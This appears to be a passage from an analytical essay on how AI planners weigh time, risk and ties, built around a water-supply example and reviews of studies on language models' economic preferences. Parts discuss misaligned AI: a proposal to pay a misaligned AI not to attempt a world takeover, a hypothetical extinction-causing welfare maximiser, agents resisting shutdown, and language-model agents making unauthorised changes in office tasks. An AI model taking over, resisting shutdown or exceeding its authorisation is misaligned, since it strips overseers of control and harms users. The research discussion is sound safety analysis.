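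The ceiling on exponential utility also helps explain why the grid example gave six different best targets. The nearest target pays 40 or nothing, and the next pays 70 or nothing. With a risk coefficient of 0.5, both are worth 1.386 under either type of discounting, because an even chance of any prize is worth at most ln(2)/0.5. The risk-averse agents therefore choose safer payoffs, which are farther away. With hyperbolic discounting they go farther still, because it discounts long delays less.

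An engineer also has to decide whether to apply the utility curve to the total or to each year's delivery. If the planner adds up the square roots of the yearly deliveries, Steady scores 63.2 and Gamble 12.2. A guaranteed 600 in year 12 would score only 24.5, so this planner would choose Steady over three times as much water with no risk. The yearly curve favors even deliveries as well as penalizing risk. A principal who wants only one of these effects needs a different formula.

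### When resources can run out

A planner can take more or less risk than its principal expects even if nobody has changed its objective. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise their expected total reward but have to stop when a budget runs out. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. An agent can't lose more than it has, so it ignores any part of a loss that exceeds the budget.

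The main example is an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a user. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when the budget reaches zero. A satisfied user adds 10 to it, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant has three options.

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
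|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer when it has plenty of satisfaction in reserve. With a budget of 10 and one round left, it gives the extreme answer, because it can lose only 10 if things go wrong, even though the user may suffer the whole loss of 100. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 would not change this choice, since the assistant would still lose only 10. Raising the reward for a neutral user above 9 would change it, because asking for more detail would then be the best option.

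If many rounds remain, a low budget has the opposite effect. The assistant has a lot of future reward to lose, so it asks for more detail and slowly builds up satisfaction, which is worthwhile only in a long enough conversation. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the agent stopped taking the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

A short horizon can therefore make a planner reckless when it is close to running out of resources. This complicates the argument that short horizons are safer, since a planner that gives little weight to the future also has little reason to protect it. The danger is greatest when the planner can lose no more than its budget but the principal can lose more.

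Jarne Ornia and colleagues use "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" to describe which actions an agent picks, and they note that these aren't the usual definitions. In the usual sense, the agent is always risk-neutral about the reward it will collect before it has to stop, which is measured in different units from the principal's gains and losses. They also assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so their model shows how these incentives arise but can't predict how strongly they affect a real system.

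### Risk aversion as a safeguard

Engineers could also choose an AI system's attitude to risk to make it safer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Its main concern is that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might try to take over the world to achieve them. Developers could pay such an AI to cooperate. But if it is risk-neutral in resources and thinks a takeover has an even chance of success, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small payment if it were slightly more likely to receive it than to succeed in a takeover.

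The proposal uses exponential utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Suppose α is 0.01, a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and a failed one leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose also that the AI sees only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

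which requires a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

An AI can be far less risk-averse than this and still accept a deal. With α = 0.000001, it is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, but it is extremely cautious at vast stakes. It would cooperate for about $3.94 million under the same assumptions, and it values an even chance of controlling the universe at less than $700,000. An engineer who tested this AI with $1,000 bets would probably conclude that it was risk-neutral, but such tests can show only that a planner is close to neutral at the stakes they cover.

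Forethought prefers exponential utility partly because the AI doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer. Trainers can also tell which gamble the AI should choose without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has. But an AI that is too risk-averse may steal because stealing is the safer bet. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk-aversion coefficient, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07.

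The AI is risk-averse about its own resources, so it could still take risks on a principal's behalf. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but has a contract that rewards risk-taking with the fund's money. In the district's case, an AI with α = 0.01 could receive $8.70 if the plan delivers 100, $18.23 if it delivers 200, $69.31 if it delivers 600 and nothing if it delivers no water. These payments make its utility rise in proportion to the litres delivered, so it would choose Gamble. Different payments could make it choose Steady, so the district would still have to decide how much risk it wanted.

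One objection to the bargain is that a very powerful AI might be surer of a successful takeover than of being paid, in which case no payment would be enough. Forethought accepts this and hopes to use earlier, weaker AIs to help align the powerful ones. Another objection is that someone else might outbid the developers for the AI's loyalty. The reply is that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, so developers with a record of keeping promises would have an advantage. But the AI would have to believe that record, which may be difficult when developers control most of the information it sees.

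Others may doubt that an intelligent AI would keep preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought replies that exponential utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Arguments about repeated bets don't undermine its preferences either, for the reason Samuelson gave. This reply is convincing about consistency, but it also implies that rationality alone won't correct a badly chosen α.

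A more serious problem is that exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is equally risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly if it also slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Forethought considers the possibility that such an AI would try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

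Payments could reduce this problem, because the AI could spend them on making a catastrophe less bad. If the AI is more than 90% sure that it could receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe, it would accept instructions that make a catastrophe about ten times as likely. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase. Forethought concedes that payments aren't a complete solution and advises against combining exponential utility with a goal of unrestricted welfare maximisation. It prefers AIs that follow instructions within fixed constraints.

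Training may also fail to produce the intended attitude to risk at high stakes, although early experiments with language models found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially but imperfectly to higher stakes. Developers can't safely test this by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but acknowledges that the gap between those tests and a real takeover would still be huge.

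## What happens when plans score equally

Even after a planner has a discount factor, a horizon and an attitude to risk, two plans can tie for the highest score. With no discount and a ten-year horizon, Quick and Steady both score 100. Aversion to risk in the total doesn't break the tie, because both deliveries are certain. But in years 11 to 20, Steady delivers another 100,000 litres and Quick delivers none, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether the people living in the district in those years get that water.

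### Where ties come from

The short horizon causes this tie, but a cap on the objective can cause it too. If the principal asks for at least 100 over 20 years, Quick and Steady are both certain to reach the target, and Steady's second 100 adds nothing to its score. Under average reward, all three plans tie because each scores zero.

Coarse scores also produce ties. Developers often train language-model agents with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so all successful runs score the same. *ProCredit* (2026) describes how a discount then favors the shorter runs, since each extra step delays the reward. An agent that pauses to check its work gets less reward than one that doesn't, even though both succeed.

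Other ties arise because the objective leaves something out. If it counts only water delivered and cost, for example, two pipelines can tie even though only one runs through an orchard.

A tie may also be temporary. Lattimore and Hutter let "some arbitrary rule" choose among equally good policies but note that the choice can affect the result if the planner's discounting changes as time passes. With a rolling ten-year horizon, the water planner counts years 2 to 11 when it plans again in year 2. Steady then still has 100 to deliver, and Quick has nothing left.

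### What each rule favours

Suppose three contractors offer to build Quick on identical terms and a fourth offers to build Steady. The planner can choose from four bids, each of which scores 100.

| Tie-breaking rule | Chance of Quick |
|---|---|
| First bid in the list | 100% or 0%, depending on the order |
| Uniform draw over bids | 75% |
| Uniform draw over plans | 50% |
| Softmax over bids | 75% |
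| Secondary objective: earliest delivery | 100% |
| Secondary objective: most even supply | 0% |

Taking the first bid is easy to program and gives the same answer every time. It favours whoever wrote the list, or whichever contractor replied first. (Language models can also be sensitive to the order of options, without any explicit rule.)

A secondary objective at least gives a reason for the choice, but somebody has to pick it, and the two in the table lead to opposite plans. It also applies only to exact ties, so if one contractor offers a single extra litre in year 1, the planner chooses Quick without considering how even the supply is.

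Another rule is to choose the plan that changes least compared with doing nothing. Which plan that is depends on what the planner measures and when. If both schemes draw on an aquifer that doesn't refill, and the planner measures the water taken, Quick has taken 100 after one year and Steady only 10, so the rule picks Steady. After 20 years, Steady has taken 200 and Quick still only 100, so the rule picks Quick.

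### Random choice depends on how options are counted

When plans tie, a uniform random draw over actions ensures that no bid gains from its place in the list, but it favors results that more actions lead to. If three tied actions lead to result X and one leads to result Y, the draw gives X 75% of the time. A contractor could therefore raise the odds of its plan being chosen by submitting the same bid under more names.

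The same problem affects softmax, a common rule that makes each option's probability proportional to e^(α × score). As *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explains, α = 0 gives random choice and an infinite α gives perfect maximisation. Tied options always get equal probabilities, whatever α is. With a finite α, duplicates can even outweigh a real difference. If Y scores d more than X, the chance of X is

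3/(3 + e^(αd))

which is above one half until αd exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. At α = 0.01 per thousand litres, Y would have to deliver 110,000 litres more than X just to have an even chance.

Engineers often get a similar effect by adding an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual bonus rewards variety in actions even when several actions have the same effect. They reward variety in the next situation instead. When each action has a certain result, their bonus for an action is

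−log(π + η)

where π is the probability of the action and η is the total probability of all other actions with the same result. Without a difference in score, the planner maximises its average bonus by giving X and Y a chance of one half each, for instance by taking each of the three routes to X one time in six.

Counting results instead of actions removes exact duplicates, but somebody still has to decide which results count as the same. If two versions of Steady differ only in the colour of the pipes, treating them as separate results lowers the chance of choosing Quick from one half to one third. Voting theory has a similar requirement called independence of clones, which roughly means that adding copies of a candidate shouldn't change who wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) extends this requirement to near-copies and shows that a standard method for learning a reward from human feedback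 doesn't meet it, because adding near-copies of existing answers can significantly change the learned reward.

### Equal, or hard to compare?

All these rules assume that tied plans are equally good. Philosophers test this kind of assumption with the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers can't have been equal.

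An engineer could apply the test to the district by asking the council to choose between Steady and a version of Quick with 1,000 extra litres. If the council now chooses Quick, the original plans were tied. If it still can't choose, they weren't equal, and the council may not know how to weigh fast relief against a lasting supply.

Philosophers disagree about what the test detects. Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Broome and others think "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, with borderline cases that more information can't settle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. One option may also be better without anyone knowing which.

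A planner that returns a complete ranking can represent only the last of these possibilities. It has to put Quick above, below or level with Steady, and if it records a tie, one extra litre will settle the choice even though the council is as undecided as before. The planner could instead return every plan that isn't worse than any other and let the council choose. The economist Amartya Sen called choosing such an option "maximization" and contrasted it with optimization, which requires an option at least as good as all the others.

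*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (2022) shows that software can plan with a partial ranking of outcomes. In one example, one action almost certainly leads to F₁. Another leads to F₂ or F₃, both better than F₁, but the agent can't control which. A planner that considers only the best single outcome it can guarantee chooses the first action. The proposed method chooses the second because either outcome would be an improvement on F₁, so it doesn't need to rank F₂ against F₃.

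Partial rankings can also lead a planner to a worse outcome through a series of switches. Suppose it chooses Quick over Steady, later switches to a slightly worse version of Steady, and then to a slightly worse version of Quick. If each pair is hard to compare, it may never pick an option worse than the one it gives up, yet it ends up with less water than it started with. Broome suggests that choosing one option over another also means rejecting anything worse than the rejected option. A planner that remembers which plans it has turned down could follow this rule, and would refuse the worse version of Steady.

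Gambles raise a problem that memory doesn't solve. The philosopher Caspar Hare's example, adapted to the district, has two options that depend on the same coin toss. The first gives the district an improved Quick on heads and an improved Steady on tails. The second gives it ordinary Steady on heads and ordinary Quick on tails. The first seems clearly better, since it offers the same chances of the same plans with a little extra water. But if the extra water is too little to settle the choice between Quick and Steady, the first option's result isn't better than the second's, whichever way the coin lands. A planner with a complete ranking avoids this conflict and takes the extra water.

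Some researchers leave gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents trained to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Adding a little reward to a longer run doesn't make such an agent prefer it to a shorter one, so the two runs fail the small-improvement test for a tie. Having no preference between lengths removes one motive for resisting shutdown. The training rewards agents for reaching each available length with equal probability and for collecting as many coins as possible within that length. In simple grid tests, the agents came close to the best possible results on both.

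### When tie-breaking affects only computing time

For a large class of problems, tie-breaking affects only speed. A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) applies it to a puzzle in which these sums are small whole numbers, so many positions tie. The algorithm's inventors wrote in 1968 that a program can break such ties arbitrarily.

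Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, studies versions of A\* that always find a lowest-cost route, but whose search time depends on how they break ties. On a small grid with a corridor to the goal and a large dead end, the algorithm examined 10 squares if it took the older of two tied squares first, and 27 if it took the newer one. Flipping the grid along its diagonal swapped these numbers. On a larger grid of the same kind, the two counts could be 204 and 10,406. Fukunaga compared nine common rules, including random choice, and found that for any two of them, each is faster than the other on some problems.

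The programmers' view holds if the cost includes everything the principal cares about and the search has time to finish. Both conditions are usually true of a puzzle, where nobody minds which of two 20-move solutions the program finds. The second can fail when there is a deadline, because a slow tie-breaking rule might leave the planner without any plan. The first fails for Quick and Steady, because the ten-year score omits half of the period the principal cares about.

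Office tasks often fail it too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, checking whether they did what the user asked and whether they changed anything else. For example, a model asked to answer a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those runs included an unauthorised change. This somewhat overstates the problem because it includes ambiguous requests, where the goal automatically counted as met and the model should have asked a question before changing anything. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The rate of unauthorised changes varied widely even between models with similar success rates. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in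 23.9%.

### Using ties and near-ties to limit side effects

Engineers can also use ties. If several plans achieve the goal, the planner can pick the one that does the least damage to everything else. It is hard, though, to define damage without listing everything that might go wrong.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving an agent a bonus for keeping other tasks possible. Every possible state of the world counts as an equally likely future goal, and a goal N steps away is worth γᴺ. An agent that breaks a vase loses part of the bonus, because it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase.

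On its own, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi would make future tasks involving it impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary agent that does nothing. If the real agent needs n steps to reach a future goal and the idle agent needs m, the goal is worth γ to the power of the larger of n and m. A goal that the idle agent could never reach is worth nothing, so the real agent has no reason to save the sushi.

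They tested the method in small grid worlds where the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In two of them, the shortest path broke a vase or left a box permanently stuck in a corner, while a longer path avoided the damage. Both paths would have scored 1 without a discount, but with γ at 0.99 the ordinary agent took the short one. A bonus for being able to return to the starting situation prevented the agent from breaking the vase but didn't protect the box, since even the careful way of moving the box was irreversible. The future-task agent avoided both side effects and left the sushi alone. In the largest puzzle, where exact calculation needed too much memory, an approximate version reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1.

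The agent gives up some discounted reward by taking a longer path, so the method is not strictly a tie-breaking rule. Krakovna and colleagues set the bonus as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its task. The effect of weighting future goals equally also depends on how situations are counted. A box that can stand in 20 places creates more possible goals than a vase that is either whole or broken, so the agent will usually lose more of the bonus by trapping the box than by breaking the vase.

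The method also needs a definition of doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing it with having done nothing from the start. In their example, an agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing at the next step breaks the vase, so a step-by-step comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of a default course of action to future work, and their proof that the method prevents meddling applies only when the result of each action is certain.

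The future-task method protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. A later method, from *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), instead defines side effects by what other agents can still do, and converts the search for the least harmful plan into an ordinary cost-minimising problem. For the district, that definition would mean counting what farmers downstream can still grow.

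Exact ties are often too rare to protect what the objective leaves out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising some features of the world can do unlimited harm to the features left out. If a river supplies both the district and a marsh, every litre taken from the marsh raises the score, so a plan that spares the marsh never ties with one that drains it.

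Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore allow a planner some slack, a fixed amount it may lose on its main task in return for fewer side effects. With an 11-year horizon, Steady scores 110 and Quick 100, so if Quick did less damage, the planner could choose it only with a slack of at least 10. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order and first excludes plans that would harm those in the agent's care. If the marsh had that protection, the planner would reject any plan that drained it, however many litres the district would gain.

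## What language-model agents do when the instruction is silent

An engineer can find the discount factor, horizon, risk attitude and tie-breaking rule in the code of the planners described so far, but not in a language model's. If the council asks a language model to plan the district's water supply and mentions only litres, the model will still recommend Quick, Steady or Gamble, even though nobody entered those settings. Researchers therefore estimate them as economists do for people, by offering the model many choices and looking for the values that best fit its answers.

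### Risk in a portfolio choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models which investment portfolio they preferred in each of a series of pairs. The prompt included each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how far the return tends to stray from its average, but no instruction about how much risk to take.

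Each model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with published weights, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that the model assigned to A and B. For the five commercial models they repeated each question, usually 20 times, and counted the answers. They showed every pair in both orders, so that any leaning towards the first option would cancel out. Then they looked for the value of β that best explained the choices if the models were maximising

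score = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A planner with β = 0 is risk-neutral in returns, and a higher β means more aversion to risk.

All twelve estimates of β were above zero, ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. These differences are large enough to change decisions. A portfolio that returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10% scores the same at β ≈ 0.0057 as one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. GPT-4o, at 0.007, should therefore prefer the safer portfolio, and GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, the riskier one. Buchanan and Foster emphasise differences between developers, and these two models show that models from one developer, OpenAI, can differ too. The gap between Google's Gemma 2 9B (0.008) and Gemma 4 31B (0.004) is similar, so a principal can't predict how cautious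 a model will be from its developer alone.

The estimates also depend on how the question is phrased. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the seven open models with the same portfolios but two other prompts, one laid out compactly like a table and one with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose".

| Model | β × 1,000, main prompt | Compact prompt | Synonym prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
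| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Switching from the main prompt to a compact layout hardly changed Gemma 4's risk attitude, but it moved Llama 3.1 8B from strongly risk-averse to practically risk-neutral. That shift was larger than the gap between any two models under the main prompt. Buchanan and Foster call risk aversion universal among the models they tested, which is true under the main prompt. Under the compact prompt, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is too close to zero to distinguish from risk neutrality.

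In a small test with four of the open models, reasoning before answering also changed β, which fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose somewhat for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. All four remained risk-averse.

### The order of the options

Some pairs contained the same portfolio twice, so a model with no preference for position would pick A and B equally often. Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and several others picked the same position almost every time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split. Under the main prompt, six of the seven open models leaned towards the first option and Gemma 4 towards the second. In effect, most of these models break ties by list order, although no programmer wrote such a rule.

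Buchanan and Foster say that the model's choice of label has no economic consequences, because the principal gets the same portfolio either way. This is correct for identical options, but their own follow-up shows that position matters in other cases too. They counted how often an open model picked the same position after they swapped the two options.

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons.
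- When a higher return came with more risk, it happened in 14% of comparisons, ranging from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B.
- When the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standard, it happened in 42%.

The order of the options therefore has little effect when the answer is obvious but a large effect when the choice depends on values. If the council's model is nearly indifferent between Steady and Gamble, its choice may depend on which plan the clerk typed first. An engineer can easily detect this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. Asking the model to reason first does not replace this check, because the effect of order became stronger in all four models tested this way, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction.

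Irrelevant options also affect the models' preferences. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, a shift in the odds of about 17%, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a shift by a factor of about 15. The models seldom reversed a clear preference. Mostly the strength of the preference changed, which affects the final choice only when the options are close.

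The models' choices were otherwise coherent. They always favoured a portfolio that was better in both respects, and their preferences were rarely circular. Claude Haiku 4.5 had circular preferences most often, with consistent rankings in 86% of cases.

### A stable attitude or a response to the question?

A model that has an attitude to risk, rather than a habit of answering one kind of question, should show it across different kinds of task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three very different tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and dividing money among investments. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4) did each task 100 times, and 100 people did them too.

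In every run, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed the decision on a five-point scale from most cautious to most aggressive. They compared decisions made at the same danger rating, hoping to distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that recognises it and takes the risk anyway.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated at only 0.33 with each of the other two, which could easily be chance with six models. Excluding a model after seeing its results weakens the finding, but perfect agreement among the other five would still be unusual if they had no stable risk attitudes.

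The measurements have other problems. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight, so the rating can't have guided the decision it is supposed to explain. The task measured caution as the ratio of sideways corrections to forward moves while the wind was pushing the drone, but a model could also score high because it navigates badly. In the triage task, the scoring penalised underestimating a patient's condition more than overestimating it, which amounts to an instruction to be careful. The task therefore shows how a model responds to such an instruction as much as what it does without one.

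Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range than the people, and they suggest that training on human feedback averages out human differences. That may be right, but six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups came from the same distribution, and the study has no models from before such training for comparison.

Sun and colleagues found that models keep their rank when the task changes, but in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, Llama 3.1 8B changed rank even when the task stayed the same. Of the seven open models, it was the second most risk-averse under the main prompt, the least under the compact one and the most under the third. The two studies share no models, and those Sun and colleagues tested are mostly much larger, so larger models may be steadier. Neither study tested that. Until one does, a ranking from one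 prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial advisers use. All six scored in the "average" band, and the paper's report that they appeared risk-neutral seems to contradict both studies. The conflict is mostly over the meaning of "risk-neutral". The test compares the respondent with other people, most of whom dislike risk, so an average score is a sign of ordinary human caution. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. A planner that is risk-neutral in dollars would choose the last, whose expected value of $5,000 is twice that of the next best, and get the highest possible score for risk-taking on that question.

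A second test by Wang and colleagues raises a more serious disagreement. They offered the models pairs of lotteries, tried to fit nearly every standard utility curve to the choices, and measured how well each curve predicted choices not used to fit it. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were trained to follow requests, the best curve predicted 94% and 83% of choices. For the versions that were only pre-trained on large amounts of text, it predicted 70% and 75%. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 came last at 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

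It makes little sense to say that last model has a risk attitude at all. Many of the best-fitting curves were also not concave, so the models took risks with some amounts that a consistently risk-averse chooser would avoid. The formula in the portfolio study couldn't have shown this, because its single risk parameter would average a model's caution in some ranges with its boldness in others.

Wang and colleagues describe their result as a contrast between instruction-tuned models and those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. These labels are hard to rely on with so few models, and Meta also used human feedback to train the instruction-tuned Llama, which had the most predictable choices of the six. Comparing pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model is cleaner, and in both families the instruction-tuned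 version was more consistent.

### How patient the models are

Fewer studies deal with time. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later to estimate κ, the hyperbolic parameter in the weight 1/(1 + κt). It was below 0.005 a day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people.

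These figures are easier to picture as the delay after which a sum loses half its value, which is 1/κ. This delay is about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the models' rates at three to eight times lower than the human rate, which implies a delay of roughly 230 to 615 days.

Models that are more patient than people may still be too impatient for the district. Even the most patient figure in that range, 615 days, corresponds to a κ of about 0.6 a year. At that rate Gamble scores 40, Steady 48 and Quick 100, so the planner picks Quick. This calculation extrapolates from answers about sums of money and fairly short delays to water twelve years away, and the models might well treat water differently. People also have reasons to prefer early money, such as interest, that don't apply to a drink of water.

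The estimates also depended on whether the model reasoned step by step first. Reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present and one with 8 billion more patient. Turning on reasoning to get better plans may therefore also change how heavily the model discounts the future, in a direction that is hard to predict.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked twelve models about much smaller sums. A typical choice was between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model saw a list of eight such questions and had to return only the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment. The researchers used this number to calculate a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

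Some models showed no meaningful time preference. Grok-3 and one of Google's Gemma models gave the same answer whatever the prompt. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to identical questions, and Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators. Because each answer was only a number, a reader cannot tell whether a model was impatient or had failed to work through the list. The amounts may also have been too small to influence a model's choices.

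The scale also has a ceiling of 0.95. If that figure refers to a four-week delay, as the choice between 19 and 20 cents suggests, it is equivalent to about 0.51 a year, so a model that didn't discount at all would get the same result as one that roughly halves the value of everything each year. The study can therefore show which models respond to a prompt, but it can't show much about how patient they are over the years that matter to a water planner.

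### A payment that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested prompts that state a horizon. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline after which results would not count. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the first payment can arrive in time, and the later sum is worth nothing however little the model discounts.

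Given a deadline, the main model in the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the late payment 47–53% of the time. The split was nearly even because the model largely followed the position of the options. Swapping them changed the answer, while the size of the late payment made practically no difference. Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the options were swapped, so in this case an explicit horizon made its choices less coherent.

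Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 consistently chose the payment that could arrive, doing so in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did this with an either-or rule of thumb that stopped working at longer horizons.

Suppose the council tells its planner to count only water delivered within ten years. A planner as unreliable as the small Qwen model could still recommend Gamble, whose water comes in year 12, because of where Gamble appears in the list. For the weaker models, writing the settings into the request isn't enough. The stronger models passed this test, but it has a single correct answer, so it doesn't show what they do when the instruction leaves the horizon open.

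### Setting the parameters on purpose

The easiest way to give a model a setting is to ask for it. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with a cautious or aggressive tone moved the questionnaire scores of all six models in the expected direction, and the instruction-tuned ones moved furthest. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B scored 22.7 with a plain prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. But a principal who wants Gamble to be worth exactly 150 can't get this by asking for "caution".

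Time preferences were harder to change by instruction. Mazyaki and colleagues told their models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the resulting discount factors. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, the two models with a reasoning ability, came near the largest possible difference. GPT-4o's discount factor moved in the wrong direction. The two reasoning models also made more patient choices when told to act as a finance minister and less patient ones in an imagined disaster. When told to act as an AI, they chose as if future-oriented.

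Examples worked no better than tone. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices from a target utility curve into the prompt, but the models' agreement with that curve didn't improve. Training with direct preference optimisation did improve it. They generated choices from six target attitudes, ranging from risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and trained the models to prefer the target's choice to the alternative. On new lotteries, the trained models agreed with the target 85–98% of the time. Choosing by the target curve would score 94–100%, because the target's choices included some random variation.

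With four options instead of two, agreement fell to 71–94%. On a questionnaire, training also shifted the models' attitude to financial risks far more than their attitude to ethical, social, recreational or health risks. A district that trained its model on lotteries for money therefore shouldn't assume that the model will treat risks to drinking water the same way.

Buchanan and Foster aimed at exact numbers. For each pair of portfolios they calculated the odds with which a chooser with the desired β would pick A, then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to bring its own odds closer. They added penalties for favouring a position or changing the odds when a worse option appeared. With a target of 0.0001 the trained model came out at 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 at 0.00456, both on portfolios it hadn't seen in training. (They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence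 intervals. By their own standard errors both fall just outside, but the misses are too small to matter.)
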